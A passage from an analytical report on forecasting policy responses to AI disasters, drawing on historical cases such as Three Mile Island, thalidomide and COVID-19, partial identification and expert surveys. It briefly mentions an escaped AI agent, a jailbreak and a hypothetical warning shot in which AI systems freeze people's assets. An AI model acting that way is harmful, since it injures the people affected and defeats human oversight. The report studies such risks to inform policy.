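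The theory predicts that such an event will draw attention to the problem and give people who already want change a chance to press for it. In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested this by comparing the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate afterwards.

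A new agenda doesn't always lead to a new law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. When people disagree deeply about an issue, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. When a new law does pass, it may only put more money into existing programmes.

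### Long stability, then rapid change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on an issue can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. Their explanation, set out with colleagues in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), starts from the fact that a government can attend to only a few issues at once and leaves the rest to small communities of officials, experts and companies. They call such a community a policy monopoly if one interest dominates it. A favourable public image protects the monopoly by discouraging outsiders from interfering.

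Policy can change quickly once people dispute that image. Reporters, legislators and courts get involved, and their interest attracts others. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium because policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in sudden bursts.

*The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 proposal for their best-known book, describes testing the idea on eight issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They coded press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data to see whether shifts in attention came before shifts in policy.

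A later test used budgets. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would contain. *A general empirical law of public budgets* finds long periods of stability with occasional large changes in many Western democracies, in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

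The work of Baumgartner and colleagues also suggests why Congress produced many AI bills after the July breach but no law. Changes in bill introductions, hearings and press coverage follow something closer to a bell curve than changes in laws and budgets do. Many people can block a law, so pressure may build for years before one passes. If the chance of a burst is 5% a year, the probability of four years without one is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The lack of a federal law is therefore to be expected whether a burst is close or not coming at all. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that their theory can't predict when a burst will happen or what it will produce.

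The two theories differ about what a forecaster should watch for. Birkland's work covers change after a recognisable event, while punctuated equilibrium also allows many small pressures to add up until policy changes. In the United States in the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify which of the three was the initial cause. A researcher who treated public worry as P and spending as R would get a large value of b, even though the hearings may have caused some of the worry.

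### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People nearby received very little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had the power to license reactors, stopped issuing operating licences. It issued the next full-power licence in August 1980, about 17 months after the accident, and more than forty others over the following nine years. It also required better emergency plans and operator training.

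lc blamed the regulation that followed for making new US plants uneconomic, but orders for new reactors had already collapsed after 1974. Baumgartner and Jones also place the change in nuclear power's image about two decades after 1955, when Americans had expected it to provide almost free electricity. That puts the change a few years before the accident. Three Mile Island hit an industry that was already losing its political protection, so a simple comparison of the years before and after exaggerates the accident's effect.

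US nuclear companies responded too, setting up an institute in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one would hurt them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that AI developers have the same problem, since an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 allows a better comparison, because many governments reacted to the same accident. A tsunami led to meltdowns in three Japanese reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Within four days, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. On 30 June, 111 days after the accident, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

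Germany could move quickly because it had planned to leave nuclear power once before. A 2002 law had limited how long reactors could run, and Angela Merkel's government had extended those limits only a few months before Fukushima. The country also had a large anti-nuclear movement and a strong Green party. Officials ordered the first shutdowns under an existing law, and a court later ruled the order closing one plant, Biblis, unlawful. The Commerce Department's AI directive of June 2026 was similarly fast and open to challenge.

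Of the roughly 30 countries that operated reactors in 2011, only a handful decided to give them up, so Germany's ban alone is a poor guide to how countries respond to a nuclear disaster. France, Britain and the United States kept their reactors and reviewed their safety. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with less than a quarter in Germany, so closing its reactors would have been far more disruptive. Even Japan, which had shut down all its reactors by 2012, began restarting some in 2015.

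### US drug law after thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Taken early in pregnancy, it could cause severe limb defects in the baby, and it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide before the company withdrew it from the West German market in November 1961.

The United States largely escaped the harm caused by thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, so thalidomide never went on general sale. Doctors did give samples to patients, and the authorities counted 17 affected children.

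On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post reported how Kelsey had kept the drug off the market. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments 87 days later. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. They also had to get consent from most people in drug trials.

Congress passed the law quickly because most of the work had already been done. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over high prices, and had introduced a bill in 1961. The thalidomide disaster revived the bill after opponents had weakened it, though his main proposals on prices still failed. The new requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. After an AI disaster, Congress might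 likewise pass whichever bill was closest to ready, even if that bill did little about the cause of the disaster.

West Germany had several thousand victims, far more than the United States, but did not pass a comparable requirement to prove effectiveness until 1976. That took about 15 years, compared with under three months in the United States. The American case also suggests that a disaster abroad and a narrow escape at home can be enough to change US law, provided that the victims are visible and a bill is already pending.

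### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Governments imposed binding restrictions within weeks to limit the spread of the virus, but preparing for the next pandemic took much longer.

In June 2024, more than four years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, its members amended the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. Members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left a disputed annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later, and countries couldn't sign until the annex was ready. The agreement doesn't let WHO order countries to impose lockdowns or require vaccination. Amending the regulations was easier than writing a treaty because they already existed.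 WHO had revised them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak.

Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. In May 2025, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. A forecaster who had scored the response as zero in 2022 would have had to revise that score, although the order fell short of the general ban whose absence Soares had cited that year and came more than five years after the pandemic began, under a different president.

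DeLeo and colleagues offer a reason for the slow response. COVID-19 harmed people everywhere over a long period, and experts had expected a pandemic, so it doesn't fit the classic definition of a focusing event. They examined New York Times stories and the Congressional Record across several outbreaks from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both. By early 2021, however, it had not led to robust learning about future pandemics. An AI disaster that unfolded gradually across many countries might draw a slow response for the same reason.

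| Case | Harm within the jurisdiction | Time to the main binding response | Response | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US | No confirmed deaths | Licensing paused at once; new rules within about 17 months | Emergency planning and training rules | A regulator with licensing powers |
| Fukushima, Germany | None | 111 days to the vote | Exit from nuclear power | An earlier exit law and a strong Green party |
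| Thalidomide, US | 17 affected children counted | 87 days after the press report | Proof of effectiveness and explicit approval | A bill and years of hearings |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Several thousand affected children | About 15 years | Proof of effectiveness | A weak drug law |
| COVID-19, international | Nearly 15 million excess deaths in two years | Over four years | Amended health regulations | Regulations from 2005 |

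In this table, the laws that came fastest followed the events that did the least domestic harm. Five cases can't establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that the response grows in proportion to the number of victims. Laws prepared in advance and existing powers explain the speed better than the number of victims does.

### The disasters people forget

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember thalidomide and Three Mile Island partly because of the reforms that followed, and writers looking for precedents tend to choose disasters with a clear political outcome.

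Suppose 20 of 100 disasters led to major reform. If people remember 90% of those 20, but only 20% of the other 80, they will remember 18 disasters with reform and 16 without. In the remembered sample, 53% of disasters led to reform, although the true figure is 20%. Adding more famous cases won't correct this. To get a fair sample, researchers have to choose disasters by how much harm they did, before checking what governments did next.

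Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) come close to this in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. They used an international database of floods, storms and other natural hazards to compare 85 countries, whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures, such as early warning systems, from 1 to 5. They checked whether countries that had more frequent or severe events in 2007–2011 than in their own past improved their scores more by 2011–2015.

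The relationship between the severity of events and the change in a country's score was very weak and slightly negative, whether severity meant deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan had events that were similarly severe relative to their own histories, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

About 74% of the countries reported some improvement in policy. Someone who looked at a single country hit by a disaster would therefore probably find better policy afterwards and might credit the disaster, even though countries with fewer disasters were improving too. Case studies of famous disasters rarely include such countries for comparison.

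The study is a limited guide to AI. Governments may have rated themselves too highly, and a few years may be too little time to pass major laws. People also can't blame a company for an earthquake, as they could for an AI disaster. The results are a reason to expect a weaker response to disasters in general than the famous cases suggest, but they don't rule out a strong response when people have someone to blame.

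### The reference-class objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no suitable reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to inform them. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

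Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since no reference class is perfect. They also accept that past catastrophes can provide qualitative insight, but they object to turning that insight into a number and basing costly public policy on it.

One reply is that q is a different quantity from the probability of extinction. By the objection's own standard, a forecast is reliable to the extent that the process behind the future event resembles the process behind past ones. A reactor meltdown doesn't resemble an escaped AI agent, but much the same legislators, regulators, courts and voters would respond to both, and the Senate's rules don't depend on what caused a disaster. Evidence of how institutions responded to other hazards may therefore help predict how they will respond to AI.

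*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, offers some support for this. Sophia Hatz, who also led the survey of local officials, argues that such comparisons don't need close similarity to be useful. Researchers can use them to describe strategic problems precisely, recognize policies that have failed before and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept these qualitative uses, which don't justify a figure such as 58%.

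Other hazardous technologies are also better guides to some responses to AI than to others. A country can tighten its drug laws without falling behind a rival, but a government that halts AI development may fear falling behind. Hatz describes how great powers seriously considered giving an international body control of nuclear technology after the Second World War. The plan failed amid secrecy, worries about sovereignty and growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. Even the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not bring a binding agreement while each side feared giving the other an advantage. Nuclear weapons may therefore be a better guide to an international pause in AI development, and drug law a better guide to safety testing within one country.

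Other hazardous technologies are least reliable for predicting how society would respond to the most important levels of AI risk, because governments and companies may behave differently when AI becomes far more dangerous. Companies also develop and sell AI for almost every industry, so a ban on AI would have more opponents than a ban on one sedative.

### Giving each case less weight

A forecaster who accepts the comparison in part can count each past disaster as less than one full observation. Suppose that a forecaster finds 10 disasters and judges that 6 led to a strong response. The uniform prior for q is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. Each strong response adds 1 to the first parameter and each weak one adds 1 to the second. The result has parameters 7 and 5, so the mean is

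7/(7 + 5) = 0.58.

The 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83.

Now suppose that the forecaster considers each of these disasters only one-fifth as informative about q as a serious AI incident would be. The 6 strong responses add 1.2 and the 4 weak ones add 0.8, which gives parameters of 2.2 and 1.8 and a mean of

2.2/(2.2 + 1.8) = 0.55.

The interval now runs from 0.12 to 0.93, about one and a half times as wide as before. The ten disasters provide as much information as two AI incidents would.

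| Weight of each past case | Mean of q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| 1/5 | 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

The discount of one-fifth is a judgement, because a statistical estimate of how well other disasters predict responses to AI disasters would require some AI disasters for comparison. Someone who finds Narayanan and Kapoor's objection decisive would choose a weight of zero and return to the prior. Someone who thinks that Congress treats all dangerous industries alike might choose one-half. A forecaster could also give thalidomide more weight than COVID-19 when predicting US law, because people could blame the thalidomide disaster on a company's product.

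The discount reflects doubt about the cases' relevance, but it doesn't correct a biased sample. If a fairer list of 10 disasters contained only 2 strong responses, the mean would be 0.25 at full weight and 0.35 at one-fifth weight. Reducing the weight of the original cases from 1 to one-fifth lowers the mean by only about 0.03, while keeping the weight at one-fifth and switching to the fairer list lowers it by 0.20.

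## How should a forecaster use evidence this thin?

A forecaster should start with the full range of answers consistent with the record, narrow it with one stated assumption at a time, and write down predictions before the next event. Surveys, experiments and simulations can help with parts of the problem, but none of them can show how a government behaves after a real AI disaster.

### The range before the assumptions

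The economist Charles Manski works on partial identification, which covers cases where the data rule out some values of a quantity but can't single out one. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) illustrates the idea with a survey in which some answers are missing. In a forecast of society's response to AI, the missing answers are the responses to circumstances that haven't occurred yet.

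Suppose a forecaster lists the circumstances that matter for the next ten years, from an alarming new model to a disaster that kills thousands, and weights each by how likely it is. Circumstances like those already observed make up 40% of the total, and 30% of those brought a strong response. If u is the unknown rate of strong responses in the other 60%, the overall rate is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6u = 0.12 + 0.6u.

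Because u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 12% and 72%. The range is 60 points wide because nobody has observed 60% of the circumstances. More alarms of the familiar kind would make the 30% more precise without narrowing the range. The observed share of 40% is itself a judgement, and if it were 20%, the range would run from 6% to 86%.

Assumptions about u narrow the range.

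| Assumption about the unobserved circumstances | Overall rate | What a forecaster has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 72% | Nothing further |
| Strong responses are at least as common as in the observed ones | 30% to 72% | Worse events never bring weaker responses |
| The rate is within 20 points of the observed one | 18% to 42% | A disaster would not transform politics |
| The rate is the same | 30% | Alarms and disasters have the same effect |

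Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The last row relies on a version of the assumption statisticians call "missing at random". That assumption is reasonable if a computer fault deleted some survey answers, but not if people refused to answer because they were embarrassed. Disasters are missing from the AI record for reasons that may also affect society's response, such as weak systems or careful developers, so the single figure of 30% is the least credible entry in the table.

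Even the second row is open to doubt, because the July breach did more harm than the June jailbreak but led to no comparable order. No evidence supports the 20-point limit in the third row, but a forecaster who states it lets readers substitute their own.

Comparing places can narrow a range too. In an example of Manski's, the data on three doctors' patients put the chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. A forecaster could do this with the United States, the European Union and China, but would have to assume that all three respond to danger at the same rate. That assumption would be hard to defend, because Germany and France reacted very differently to Fukushima.

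Someone with a decision to make can use even a wide range. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Still, a common complaint is that such wide ranges are useless. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early version of the method in 1954, later played it down because the figures it produced were too large to be useful.

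Suppose a funder can pay for draft laws, which are useful only if a strong response comes, or for computer security, which is useful either way. The whole budget is worth the overall rate (0.12 to 0.72) if spent on laws and 0.4 if spent on security. Spending everything on laws risks a regret of 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, and spending everything on security risks 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. If a share s goes to laws, the two possible regrets are 0.28s and 0.32(1 − s). The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens when s is about 0.53 and each regret is about 0.15. So the funder can sensibly split the budget roughly in half without settling on a single value for the rate.

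### What expert judgement adds

Experts can supply the assumptions that the data don't. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions) when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also said 50% by 2030.

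Those who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. A later decision by Google gave the second group some support. In September it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

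On 26 June, 16 days after the survey closed, OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Unlike the directive to Anthropic, this affected an initial release. But it was a request that OpenAI accepted, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the government had "restricted" anything. Depending on how that word is read, an event that the median expert gave even odds of happening by 2030 either happened within weeks of the survey or has not happened yet.

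The experts' figures are also little help in estimating b, because they fit both a low value and a high one. Taken at face value, they mean that if no government has acted by 2028, there is a one-in-three chance that one will by 2030, and if none has acted by then, an even chance that one will by 2034. That is about 18% a year until 2030 and about 16% a year after that, so the yearly chance hardly changes. Perhaps the experts expect AI to become more dangerous without making governments any more willing to act, which would mean a low b. Or perhaps they do expect danger to push governments into action, which would mean a high b, but are unsure how reluctant governments are and would take each year without a restriction as a sign of greater reluctance.

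It helps to ask what would follow from a particular event, as the institute did earlier in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The study asked people how various events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One event was a warning shot in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, five experts gave this a 37% chance by 2030 and said it would multiply their estimate of extinction by 1.9. That would raise the expert group's average estimate from 17% to about 32%.

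A warning can make extinction seem more likely because it would reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought, though it might also lead them to do something about it. The 32% combines these two effects. Nobody asked the experts to estimate them separately, so the 32% could mean that they expect the event to reveal a danger of 34% and the response to remove about 5% of that danger, or that they expect it to reveal a danger of 51% and the response to remove about 37% of it.

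Only four to six experts answered each question, so the numbers are fragile. When a reader queried the result, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that it was wary of reading too much into any one figure. It added that in another of its studies, a group of worried participants who overlapped with these experts said their estimate would fall after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. Among the eight superforecasters, the same warning shot multiplied the estimate by 13 on average, but only because one person went from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven, on average, didn't change theirs.

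Another question came closer to q, the chance that a serious incident leads to a strong response. Seven superforecasters gave a 6% chance that by 2050 AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. That forecast implies a 50% chance of an ineffective response after such a disaster if they thought the disaster had a 12% chance of happening, but only a 10% chance if they thought it had a 60% chance.

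Experts also disagree so much that a forecast can depend on who is on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical of the risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far towards the other.

A record of scored forecasts would show whose judgement to trust, but there may not be one for AI policy. The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The institute does not yet know whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

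### Experiments, exercises and models

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a disaster, which the record can't. A researcher could show a report of an imaginary AI disaster to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators, then ask the whole group which laws they would support. Random choice makes the two halves alike on average in party and everything else that Z covers, so a difference in their answers would be an effect of the imaginary disaster.

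But the effect would be on what legislators say, and their general support for regulation may not extend to any particular policy, as with the local officials after ChatGPT's release. Legislators responding to an imaginary disaster also face no pressure from lobbyists, party leaders or angry voters. Manski warns that an experiment may be reliable for the people in it and still reveal little about everyone else. If the participants make up a quarter of the people who would decide, and 60% of them support a ban, support among all the decision-makers could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The method also assumes that one person's reaction doesn't depend on other people's, which is false in a legislature.

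Crisis exercises, in which officials act out their response to an invented emergency, let people react to one another. They are good at exposing practical problems, such as overlooked legal powers and confusion about who is in charge. In June 2026 the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, and Gold reports that AI companies were confused about who was directing policy. An exercise might have revealed that confusion in advance. But exercises can't show how often governments act, because the organisers choose the emergency, few groups take part, and officials don't risk losing an election over their decisions.

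Some researchers replace the officials with AI agents, which are cheap enough to run thousands of times. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,233 laws and other policy documents to check such simulations against what really happened. In one test, agents playing governments and companies formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers told the agents to reach across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions did. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. Running such a simulation more times would only measure the effect of the instruction more precisely.

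Le and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict which measures would be adopted. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on adopted and failed measures, so always predicting failure scores 0.5. The model scored 0.80 when given only the bill and 0.89 when also given earlier events. But a simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so most of the model's apparent skill may come from some legislatures passing a far larger share of their bills than others.

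Only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015 became law, and this base rate of 2.5% is already hard for a forecaster to beat. Models based on such rates can describe ordinary lawmaking, but their data include no legislature after an AI disaster, so applying them to that case would be what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation".

### A procedure

A forecaster could put these pieces together in five steps.

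1. Estimate governments and developers separately. For governments, R could be the chance of a binding restriction within a year of an event, and for developers the number of weeks they stop training. The two also affect each other. A law can make a company confident enough in its rivals to pause, and a voluntary pause can make a law seem unnecessary.

2. Keep several curves. Climate scientists have dozens of models and no agreed way to pick the best, and Manski recommends that they use all the credible ones side by side instead of merging them into one projection. The three curves compared earlier predict responses of 100, 43 and 20 at the highest level of danger. Their average, 54, is a response that none of them predicts.

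3. Spell out the politics. One scenario might have a divided government until January 2029, another a new president who wants strict limits, and a third a confrontation with China. A workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute began in this way, with four possible states of the world in 2030. To put probabilities on the scenarios, a forecaster could borrow the method that Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, used with six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who investigated and discussed the question before giving the estimates that the organisers combined.

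4. Carry the whole range through to the result. In the ten-year example at the start, the risk was 26.3% without a response and 10.6% if a response cut the hazard by 90% after year three. If the chance of that response is between 12% and 72%, the overall risk is between 15% and 24%. A reader who would make the same decision at 15% as at 24% doesn't need a better estimate.

5. Write the predictions down before the next event, with a deadline and a rule for settling them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has held ten of the warning-shot study's questions in public since August 2024. The argument over GPT-5.6 suggests adding a sentence on whether requests count.

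### Tests for 2027

Several results are due soon. Le and colleagues have stored 68 predictions about pending measures, to be scored once the old Congress adjourns on 3 January. If those measures pass at the usual federal rate, only one or two will become law, so the scores will provide little evidence of whether the model can predict which measures will pass. The tests below concern society's response more directly.

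| Deadline | Test | What a yes would suggest | Why a no would be weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | Anthropic extends its delay to pre-training | A developer will accept a growing cost without an incident | It may have finished the safety work |
| February | Trump's Super Intelligence Force recommends binding limits | Officials see more danger than the president has admitted | Members may avoid contradicting him |
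| 31 December | The new Congress enacts binding safety rules for frontier developers | Concern can overcome a reluctant president | A veto or a Senate minority can block a popular bill |
| 31 December | New York penalises or sues a developer under its frontier AI law | State rules have force in practice | Developers may be complying |
| 31 December | The EU restricts a model under the AI Act | The response doesn't depend on American politics | A company may withdraw the model first |

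A single result will rarely do much to show which forecaster is right. The earlier forecaster gave even odds that the July breach would eventually lead to a binding federal law, after 18 months on average. A second might give the same odds but expect the law to take three years on average. Since no law has passed yet, the first should now put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 22%, and the second at 14%. If a law passes by then, the odds in favour of the first forecaster's view rise by a factor of about 1.6. If none passes, they fall by about a tenth.

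Most of these tests concern ordinary politics, so a forecaster should add predictions that apply only if something worse happens. For example, a forecaster might write, "If AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people in 2027, the US government will issue a binding order limiting the training or release of frontier models within 90 days." This prediction counts only if such an event occurs, and it will have been recorded before anyone knew what the government would do.
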